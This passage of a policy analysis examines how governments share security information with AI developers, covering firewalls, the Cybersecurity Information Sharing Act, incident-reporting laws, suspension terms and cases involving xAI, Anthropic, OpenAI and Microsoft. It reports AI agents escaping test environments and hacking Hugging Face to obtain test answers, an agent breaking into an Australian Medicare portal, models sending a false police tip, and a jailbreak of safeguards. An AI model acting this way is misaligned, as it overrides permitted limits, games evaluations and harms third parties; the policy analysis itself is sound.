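An industry consortium would know more about the technology and could update its standards quickly. But its members would have to be willing to expose one another's failures. The electricity industry relied on voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not follow them fully. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalize violators.

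Current American arrangements are closest to voluntary collaboration, and Mitch and colleagues treat intelligence sharing as part of that approach. Voluntary collaboration requires little of companies, so it is easy to start, but if a company breaks its promises, an agency can do little except stop cooperating. The government could combine approaches, for instance by sending urgent warnings to all developers and reserving detailed intelligence for authorized ones.

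Enforcing the terms would take staff as well as legal authority. The office that enforces US health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, even as complaints and incidents rose substantially. Delays in the government's cloud security program led some agencies to use services the program had not authorized. An intelligence official with an urgent warning to share would have even more reason to bypass a slow authorization process.

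### The conflict over firewalls

An agency can encourage a company to report more by promising a firewall, a rule against using information given for safety purposes for punishment, procurement or competition. But the company may also use the firewall to avoid the consequences of serious misconduct.

Suppose the developer's agent breaks into another company's servers again, and the developer reports it the next day. A narrow firewall would stop a regulator from using the report as evidence, but the regulator could still prove the break-in from the victim's records. A broad firewall would protect the developer from any penalty for the incident. This would give the developer more reason to report, but it could leave the victim with no remedy and let the developer repeat a careless test without being penalized.

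### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets the main US limits on how governments may use cyber threat information that companies share with them. Under the text in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, federal agencies may use this information only for listed purposes, including cybersecurity, preventing specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. The Act bars governments at every level from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. The information is also exempt from public records requests, and companies do not lose trade secret protection by sharing it.

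The Act's liability section, published on GovInfo, also protects companies that follow the Act's procedures from lawsuits over sharing or receiving the information. It does not remove liability for the incident itself. A hospital could not sue the developer merely for giving the attackers' prompts to the government, but it might still sue over the model's weak safeguards.

The ban on regulatory use has exceptions too. Because it covers only lawful activities, it does not clearly protect a company that broke the law. Agencies may also use the information to inform cybersecurity regulations. Prosecutors may use it to pursue certain crimes, including those in section 1030 of the federal criminal code, the main anti-hacking statute. A developer that reported its own agent's break-in might be giving evidence to prosecutors, though it is unclear when an unintended break-in by an AI agent would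 be a crime.

In the hospital case, the developer could probably reply directly to the NSA with technical details, because the NSA would write first. The safe harbor generally requires companies to send electronic reports through a system at the Department of Homeland Security, but messages about a threat indicator that someone has already shared are exempt.

The Act also gives some support to agencies that want to set terms. A recipient must follow any lawful restriction the sharing agency places on its use of the information. Under the Act, receiving one indicator does not entitle a company to similar ones, so an agency could suspend sharing without violating any such right. But the Act does not require a recipient to act on a warning, so if the NSA wants the developer to promise a repair, it has to get that promise separately.

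According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the Act will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it, and it has already lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Senator Rand Paul has held up a long-term renewal because he wants changes that address free speech concerns.

Congress has at least two ways to extend the Act. The House has passed a long renewal as part of its defense bill, which would also add a definition of AI to the Act, MeriTalk reported. Temporary funding bills have also carried short extensions. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a package that would include temporary funding and possibly the defense bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Representative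 Joe Courtney expects temporary funding to continue into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. As of December 5, Congress had not extended the Act beyond December 11.

It is hard to say how much a lapse would matter. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk". But the 2025 lapse appears to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may keep sharing through a short gap if they expect Congress to renew the law, but they might share less during a long one.

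An agency could write similar protections into its own agreement with a developer, so that they would not depend entirely on Congress. But the agency could make promises only about its own conduct, so a state attorney general or a customer could still sue.

### The liability proposal of November 2026

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that in October 2026 the Trump administration was embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. That month, the White House's AI task force warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

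In November the task force changed its approach. It asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites what an unnamed official told Bloomberg. Officials thought agencies' standards for responding to cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

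Reports differ on who would get this liability relief. Shorouk News describes it as an incentive for AI companies. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that it is meant for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. CNA reported that on November 12 the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, separately from the reporting standards for AI developers.

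In the hospital case, a hospital with reasonable defenses did little to cause the attack, and relief might encourage it to report quickly. The developer's weak safeguards, however, helped the attackers. Extending the relief to developers might bring in useful reports, but it would remove one of the few legal pressures on them to prevent such attacks.

The 12-month limit also means that a company reporting an incident in the eleventh month may fear enforcement in the thirteenth. Agencies could solve this by promising that reports made during the 12 months stay protected afterwards. They could also grant relief only for prompt, truthful reports, so that a company that hid an incident would get none.

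### State and European reporting rules

New York and Illinois have passed incident-reporting laws that use California's narrow definition of an incident. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the fourth is deception by a model. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*.

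Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to a July 2026 incident in which agents built on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. The incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so only the deception category could apply. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the legal sense, and it is even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under these laws to report it.

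Even a mandatory report does not have to contain much more than the date and a short summary, so an official judging the company would learn almost nothing about how it detected the break-in or how quickly it told the victim. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice while they are still dealing with an incident and a fuller report afterwards, and that authorities have powers to investigate.

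The reports may also not reach the officials who need them. Some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their own internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena want states to share this information with federal officials, who are better placed to deal with threats to national security. But a company may tell a state safety office less if it expects federal prosecutors to read the report. States could require federal recipients to accept the same limits on use that bind the state.

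Congress might also override the state laws. A draft bill released in June 2026 would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office both supervises the most capable general-purpose models and receives confidential information about them, including reports of serious incidents. This helps the office check a company's reports against its other records. But a company may still fear reporting to an authority that can take action against it, since confidentiality only keeps the report from competitors and the public. Because reporting is a legal duty, the office can demand information without offering a firewall between reporting and enforcement, though it may get shorter and more cautious reports than a separate safety body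 would.

European reports might eventually help American officials too. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have suitable confidentiality agreements.

A reasonable compromise would separate the staff who receive reports from those who punish companies, as some aviation reporting schemes do. This separation would protect prompt, complete and truthful reports, but enforcers could still prove the same facts with other evidence. It would not protect concealment or the deliberate misuse of government information. The developer in the hospital case would therefore get some protection for the near-miss it reported on time, but none for its earlier seven weeks of silence.

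### When the threat of suspension works

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it. This gives companies a reason to report. But a company could submit trivial reports or misuse the information it receives, so it must also risk losing access for doing either.

A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows when that threat might work. A developer keeps the terms if

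*qVδ*(1 − *δⁿ*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *G*

*G* is the company's one-time gain from breaking the terms, and *V* is what access to government information is worth to it in each period. *q* is the chance that the agency detects the breach, and *n* is the number of periods for which it then suspends the company. *δ* is how much the company values a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. If *δ* is 0.9, losing 10 units next period is as bad for the company as losing 9 now, and losing 10 the period after is as bad as losing 8.1 now. The left side of the formula is the sum of these discounted losses multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

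Suppose *V* is 10, *G* is 15 and *δ* is 0.9. The company breaks the terms whenever its expected loss is below 15.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss from a four-period suspension | Expected loss from permanent exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 18 |

A four-period suspension deters the company if the agency detects half of all breaches, but not if it detects a fifth. Permanent exclusion deters it in both cases. At the lower detection rate, a temporary suspension would have to last 18 periods to work, unless the agency could combine a four-period suspension with a fine worth about 44 units to the company.

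Permanent exclusion has serious drawbacks. The company can no longer be motivated to repair its conduct by the prospect of regaining access, and the government may permanently lose the company's reports. If the agency excludes an innocent company by mistake, that company loses 90 units of value, compared with 31 under a four-period suspension. Improving detection is usually better, for example with marked copies, retests and protection for whistleblowers. In this example, a four-period suspension is enough to deter violations once the chance of detection reaches about 49%.

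### Why urgent warnings should continue

The calculation assumes that the agency will withhold everything that makes up *V*, but it probably won't withhold urgent warnings. When hackers are inside the developer's network, withholding a warning doesn't reverse an earlier breach of terms. With the earlier numbers for a theft warning, staying silent would lose a net benefit of 57.5 units, and much of that loss would fall on people outside the company.

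The developer may reasonably expect the NSA to send the warning whatever the agreement says, so the threat to withhold it has little effect on the developer's behavior. Suppose urgent warnings account for 7 of the 10 units of *V*. The agency can then credibly threaten to withhold only 3 units per period. With a 50% chance of detection, the developer would lose an expected 13.5 units even if the penalty were permanent exclusion, which is less than the 15 it gains by breaking the terms.

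Withholding a classified warning from one developer would hardly deter the others, because they would not know it had been withheld. If the NSA had to warn the hospitals anyway, the hospitals could pass the warning on to the developer.

The agency should therefore announce that urgent warnings about a company's own systems and models will continue during a suspension. Few companies believed the threat to withhold these warnings, so giving it up would lose very little deterrence. The proposal from Kolt and colleagues would need the same exception. Suspension can still cover regular briefings, other companies' incident reports and detailed intelligence that the developer does not urgently need. If losing these is too small a penalty, the government needs fines or other legal sanctions.

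### Suspension, appeal and restoration

In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators seldom used their harshest penalties and usually gave companies a chance to correct problems first. An agency that shares information with AI developers could do the same. Suppose it gives the developer a list of weapons subjects that nobody may train on, and a marked phrase from the list later appears in the output of the company's new model. The agency could take these steps:

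1. It tells the company within two working days which term it seems to have broken and shows as much of the evidence as secrecy allows. It pauses new weapons information immediately, but urgent warnings continue.
2. The company secures every copy of the list and has ten days to reply. It might show, for example, that a contractor put the file in the wrong folder.
3. An official with no role in the company's contracts or in any political dispute with it decides what happened and gives written reasons. A harmless paperwork error brings a warning. Carelessness brings a suspension of a few months from the kind of information the company mishandled. Deliberate misuse or concealment brings a longer suspension from all sensitive information.
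4. The company agrees to a repair plan. Mitch and colleagues suggest deadlines of 30 days for critical security failures and 90 days for moderate ones, with monthly meetings to check progress. In this case the company might have to remove the file from its training data and withdraw the affected model until it passes a new test.
5. The company can appeal to a small panel outside the agency, whose members have the necessary clearances and no financial interest in any developer. The panel decides within 30 days, and the pause on weapons information remains in force until then.
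6. The agency restores access in stages once an outside auditor has confirmed the repair. It starts with information that would do little harm if it leaked, marks each copy, and adds more sensitive items after six months without another breach.

Every suspension should have an end date. The agency should extend a suspension only if the repair is incomplete or new evidence against the developer emerges, as in the procurement test of present responsibility. If a developer refuses to repair anything, the agency can keep renewing the suspension, with written reasons each time, while still warning the developer about attacks that endanger other people.

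## How governments have treated AI developers under criticism

No government is known to have suspended an AI developer by steps like these. But since 2025 governments have had to keep dealing with several companies whose conduct alarmed them or their critics. Their treatment of these companies is the closest thing to evidence on whether a developer's record affects the information it receives.

A government can give a developer information, buy its product or test its models, and it can do any of these without the others. Public debate about these cases often merges the three decisions. One example is a March 2026 press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok*. The Pentagon had agreed to run Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, on classified systems. Software on a closed network can process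 secrets without anyone at its developer seeing them. Whether xAI's staff can see classified information depends on who runs and maintains the system, and the agreement does not appear to be public.

### xAI

In 2025 Grok produced an antisemitic tirade, which xAI blamed on an "unintended update", according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). That August, hundreds of thousands of users' private chats appeared on Google. In January 2026, researchers estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, and several state attorneys general and US allies opened investigations. Although the images are the worst of this conduct, the exposed chats are better evidence of whether xAI would keep a government document confidential.

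Federal agencies also had doubts about Grok. Senator Warren (2026) listed them in a March 15, 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, relying mainly on Wall Street Journal reporting. A classified NSA review had reportedly found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had concerns too. People who had reviewed Grok for the government thought it unusually susceptible to data poisoning. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and then stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

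The purchases went ahead despite this. In July 2025, days after the antisemitic posts, the Pentagon chose xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI's contract was worth up to $200 million. The agreement on classified systems followed in February 2026. Warren gave the Pentagon until March 30 to provide a copy of the agreement and say whether it had required xAI to address the problems that the NSA and the General Services Administration had found. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly.

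It is also unclear whether the NSA told xAI what its review had found, although that decision matters most here. If Grok is easy to poison, only xAI can make it more robust, and a short description of the weakness would have revealed little about how the NSA tests models. When an agency keeps such a finding from the developer while another part of the government installs the product, the government neither avoids the weakness nor helps the developer fix it.

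xAI signed a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on May 5, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreement covers models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed. The agreement gave CAISI a way to examine xAI's next model before its public release. Critics could see the agreement as a reward for a company that had done little to earn one, but a testing body has more to learn from a developer with weak safeguards than from a careful one.

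The government has since come to rely on xAI. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement that Grok had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran (Fields 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). The statement was evidence in a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, accuses xAI of illegally polluting the air near its data center outside Memphis. Stanley called the data center "vital" to national security, and the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case. An official who wanted to deny xAI some kind of intelligence would now have to argue for that within a government that defends the company in court. On August 31 the Pentagon also added Grok and ChatGPT to its staff AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

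### Anthropic

Anthropic had already clashed with Trump's advisers over AI regulation when it fell out with the Pentagon over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply chain risk, the first time a US business had received that label. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the label barred the armed forces from using the models and defense contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

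The US government's purchasing decision did not end its exchange of security information with Anthropic. After Anthropic finished Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, it consulted national security agencies on which companies should get the model first. US agencies also used Mythos to look for holes in their own classified systems and found some, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said Mythos had broken into almost all of those systems within hours. The government was therefore using the model on some of its most sensitive networks while officially considering the company a supply chain risk.

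Anthropic's conduct did cause trouble soon afterwards. Officials had approved its list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. But the episode damaged trust, and the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, on June 9.

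Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the problem. On the evening of June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a license. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

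The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in between. According to David Sacks, the White House adviser, the government told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Officials spent about 24 hours trying to arrange a voluntary withdrawal, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, and one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official told Axios that colleagues who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance now regretted it (*They screwed us*, 2026).

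A source familiar with Anthropic's side said that US officials telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and demanded that it withdraw the models within 90 minutes (Demir, 2026, *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*). According to the source, Anthropic immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it. The written order came at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and it had to guess which report the order was based on.

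Anthropic's guess was apparently right, and its technical argument was good. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same. The June 12 statement had not mentioned the exploit code, which makes the officials' alarm a little easier to understand.

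Even if the officials were right about the danger, they had little reason to be vague. Anthropic needed the details to fix the problem, since an engineer can do very little in 90 minutes with a verbal description. A leak would not have exposed a spy, because the finding came from Amazon, which had already told Anthropic about it.

Albergotti reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House did not raise this in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. The group may have been the telecommunications company that Anthropic had already cut off. If it was someone else, the government withheld threat intelligence from the company best placed to find the intruder's account.

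The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's evidence together, and Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Testing therefore continued while sales were blocked, and it helped end the dispute. Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. Its announcement does not list anything the government would provide in return.

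Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity, and that the department may reimpose a license requirement if the company breaks its commitments, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. This is the clearest case of the US government tying a benefit to a developer's future conduct, but the benefit is permission to sell a model abroad and to foreign nationals, not access to intelligence.

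The episode may also have discouraged other companies from sharing safety findings with the government. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported a safety finding, and within about a day the government had forced Anthropic's best products off the market. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched". Jassy may not have expected the government's response, since he also told Bessent that he was worried about every leading company's models.

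Anthropic's autumn disclosure is closer to the ordinary meaning of a conduct record than the contract dispute is. On October 9 it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including sites run by US government agencies. In one case a model submitted visa applications. In another, in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable". Anthropic described the harm as minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

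The administration's Super Intelligence Force took the visa applications as its first case. That week its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The leaders did not say how long a delay is too long or what the penalty would be, and the task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. A month later, it recommended relief from liability for cyber incidents.

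Defense undersecretary Emil Michael is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. His department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two are opponents in court. Unless the system keeps companies' reports separate from that litigation, Anthropic would be reporting its security failures to its legal opponent.

### OpenAI

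In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Governments learned only in September that something similar had happened in Australia a month earlier. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and read non-public files. It found no patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

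Documents that the government tabled in parliament allow the delay to be measured accurately, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. The agent broke in early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10.

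Most press reports gave the delay as 84 days, counting from June 18, US time. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for roughly the first 55 of those days, which suggests poor monitoring rather than concealment. It did know for at least the last 29 days, nearly twice the 15 that California allows for reporting serious incidents, though California's law probably did not cover this one. OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

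OpenAI also chose a poor channel, sending the notice to an inbox for tips from the public when it could have telephoned a senior official. The email was useful because it described the weakness, explained what the model had done on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch here" (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

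The Australian government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took until September 15 to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. A government that wants prompt reports needs a known contact to receive them, and the lack of one would also have slowed a warning from the government to the developer.

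Albanese made the breach public on September 24 and set up a taskforce to review how agencies handle such incidents. A separate inquiry will consider whether anyone broke the law, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the intrusion.

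None of these measures reduced technical contact with OpenAI. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's staff briefed them on September 22, so if Australia had responded to the late notice by refusing to talk to OpenAI, its investigators would have known less. A government usually needs the company's logs and engineers more after an incident than before it.

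Other governments do not seem to have changed their cooperation with OpenAI either. AISI was sharing findings from its own tests with the company in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to its portal in late August, when the Hugging Face incident was public but the Australian one was not. The White House accepted OpenAI's signature on its safety accord on September 29, five days after Albanese's announcement.

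OpenAI had faced one restriction in June, before either incident was public. At the administration's request, it limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The administration made this request even though OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House than Anthropic was, so its concern about Fable was probably not just a continuation of its quarrel with Anthropic. But OpenAI could still serve some customers, while Anthropic received an order that shut its models down.

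### Chinese developers

Critics mostly accuse Chinese developers of copying. In an advisory of September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the United States that July.

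When the agencies published the signs of a distillation campaign, they also told the six accused companies what to avoid. They presumably thought reaching every American developer at once was worth that risk, or kept their best indicators for private briefings. No public evidence confirms that any such briefings took place.

CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 bear more directly on whether governments should share information with developers. CAISI did not need either developer's cooperation, because anyone can download the models. There is no public sign that it sent the developers anything beyond what it published, and it has no known agreement with any Chinese company.

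Sending nothing more may be sensible when the findings are about how well a model writes software. It would be harder to defend if CAISI found that a Chinese model gave real help to someone growing a pathogen. People around the world use these models, and an epidemic would harm people regardless of who trained the model that contributed to it. A private warning might lead the developer to remove the ability from its next model. But it might also reveal to a rival state what American weapons experts consider dangerous, so CAISI could share only the general subject and its conclusion.

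The companies' nationality probably explains their treatment better than their records do. A Chinese developer with an excellent safety record would still have no way to get American classified intelligence, and CAISI would probably still publish its results without consulting the developer.

### Companies under investigation and the cryptography warning

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies have disclosed that their agents got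 out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These investigations may be justified, but they complicate efforts to get voluntary reports. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is asking companies to report their failures promptly while his agency gathers evidence against two of them. The European case is similar, since the companies' own disclosures seem to have drawn the Commission's attention.

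Investigation did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from talking to governments that autumn. On December 5 they jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had heard from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported.

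This was about as sensitive as information from developers to a government can be, and it came from two companies with recent records of late notification. It shows that an investigation need not end cooperation on a matter of national security. But it is weak evidence about how companies under investigation will report their own incidents. Announcing a flaw in somebody else's mathematics involves no admission of fault and publicizes what a company's models can do, while reporting a break-in by the company's own agent may give the FTC evidence against it.

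The companies also had to warn the government first, whatever they thought of it, because publishing the methods would have helped attackers, and because the government protects networks that depend on the affected cryptography and can persuade others to replace it. On December 2, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards. It is not publicly known what the government has told the two companies in return, such as whether a hostile state has already found the same weaknesses.

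### Whether conduct affects access

The table separates the three kinds of dealing with the US government.

| Developer | Information from the government | Purchase | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No known change | Pentagon contract from July 2025, classified use agreed in February 2026 | CAISI agreement from May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Few details before the June order, then joint work on the repair | Agencies told to stop using its models, though some used Mythos to find flaws | Continued throughout |
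| OpenAI | No known change | Pentagon contract from July 2025, portal from August 2026 | CAISI agreement since 2024 |
| Chinese developers | Public advisory and reports only | None known | CAISI tests downloadable models without an agreement |

Safety records do not explain the purchases. xAI won classified work despite failing the Future of Life Institute's index, and Anthropic lost its government business despite ranking first. The administration may reward companies it likes, or a military buyer may care less about a supplier's general safety record than about whether the supplier will restrict how the military uses its product. Both explanations fit the facts, but neither supports the idea that a company can earn government business by being careful. Sacks denies that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the June order.

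Testing varied much less. CAISI kept testing Anthropic's models during the June dispute and added xAI's models to its testing within months of the scandal over sexual images.

The strongest evidence that a developer's conduct affects its access to government information is Anthropic's expansion of the Mythos list. The company went beyond what officials had approved, officials trusted it less, and the NSA reportedly began to press for controls. However, the result was a restriction on who could use Anthropic's models rather than on the information it received. Officials withheld the details of the jailbreak from the company a few days later, but haste explains that at least as well as distrust, and no one has cited a rule that they were following.

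No government in the four cases has said publicly that it withheld a warning or a test result because of a developer's record, but some of the relevant dealings are secret. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the administration was working with companies on safety measures it had not disclosed, and lawmakers were already criticizing its approach to AI as "ad-hoc".

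## What happened in other fields

The AI cases are recent, and much about them is secret. Older fields provide better evidence of what happens when someone shares safety information with a recipient that has leaked, broken the law or hidden a mistake. Microsoft warns security companies about flaws in its software, British police brief banks on suspected criminals, the United States has helped other countries guard their nuclear weapons, and American officials exchange safety reports with airlines.

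### Microsoft's early warnings

In 2008 Microsoft began giving selected security companies early details of Windows flaws through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), under non-disclosure agreements. The companies can use the details to build protection against attacks before most customers have installed the patch, but an attacker could use them to exploit the flaws before that protection is ready.

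Within four years, a member had leaked information from the program. On March 13, 2012, Microsoft released a patch for a critical flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Two days later it found public code that used the flaw to crash computers, and the code appeared to match details it had given MAPP members, according to Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012). Seven weeks later it named the source as Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company. Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that DPTech had broken its agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. Microsoft also tightened its controls on the other members. The announcement did not mention an appeal or a way to rejoin.

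eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* reported that the leak gave hackers the code before Microsoft could release a patch. Microsoft's own dates put the patch two days before it found the code, so a customer who updated at once was probably safe. The leaked details were about to lose most of their value anyway, which limited the damage.

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to compromise dozens of government agencies and corporations, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP leak had helped the hackers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in the same month Microsoft cut back what it gives MAPP members in countries, including China, that require companies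 to report vulnerabilities to the government.

About a dozen Chinese companies were members at the time. They used to receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that they now get "a more general written description" when Microsoft releases the patch. This is a commercial version of a tear line. The companies can still protect their customers, but later and less precisely.

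Microsoft had expelled DPTech for DPTech's own conduct, but the 2025 limits apply to every member in the affected countries, whatever its conduct. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly which member leaked the SharePoint details, if any did. The limits are hard on an honest Chinese company, but there is a good reason for them, since a company can't promise to keep a secret from its government if the law obliges it to tell. An agency dealing with a foreign AI developer would have to check for similar laws, and if the agency found one, a spotless conduct record would not help the developer.

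### When the sharer is a state

Microsoft could act quickly because it was enforcing a private contract, which also bans members from taking part in offensive attacks. A government agency that cut off an AI developer might have to justify itself to an inspector general, a court or Congress. By sharing information, the agency would also risk other people's secrets. DPTech leaked details that belonged to Microsoft, but the NSA's warning about the hospitals depends on an informant.

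An intelligence agency also has more mixed motives than Microsoft, which wants people to stop exploiting flaws in its software. The agency sometimes wants to keep a flaw secret so that it can use the flaw for spying, and it could cite a developer's poor record as an excuse for saying nothing.

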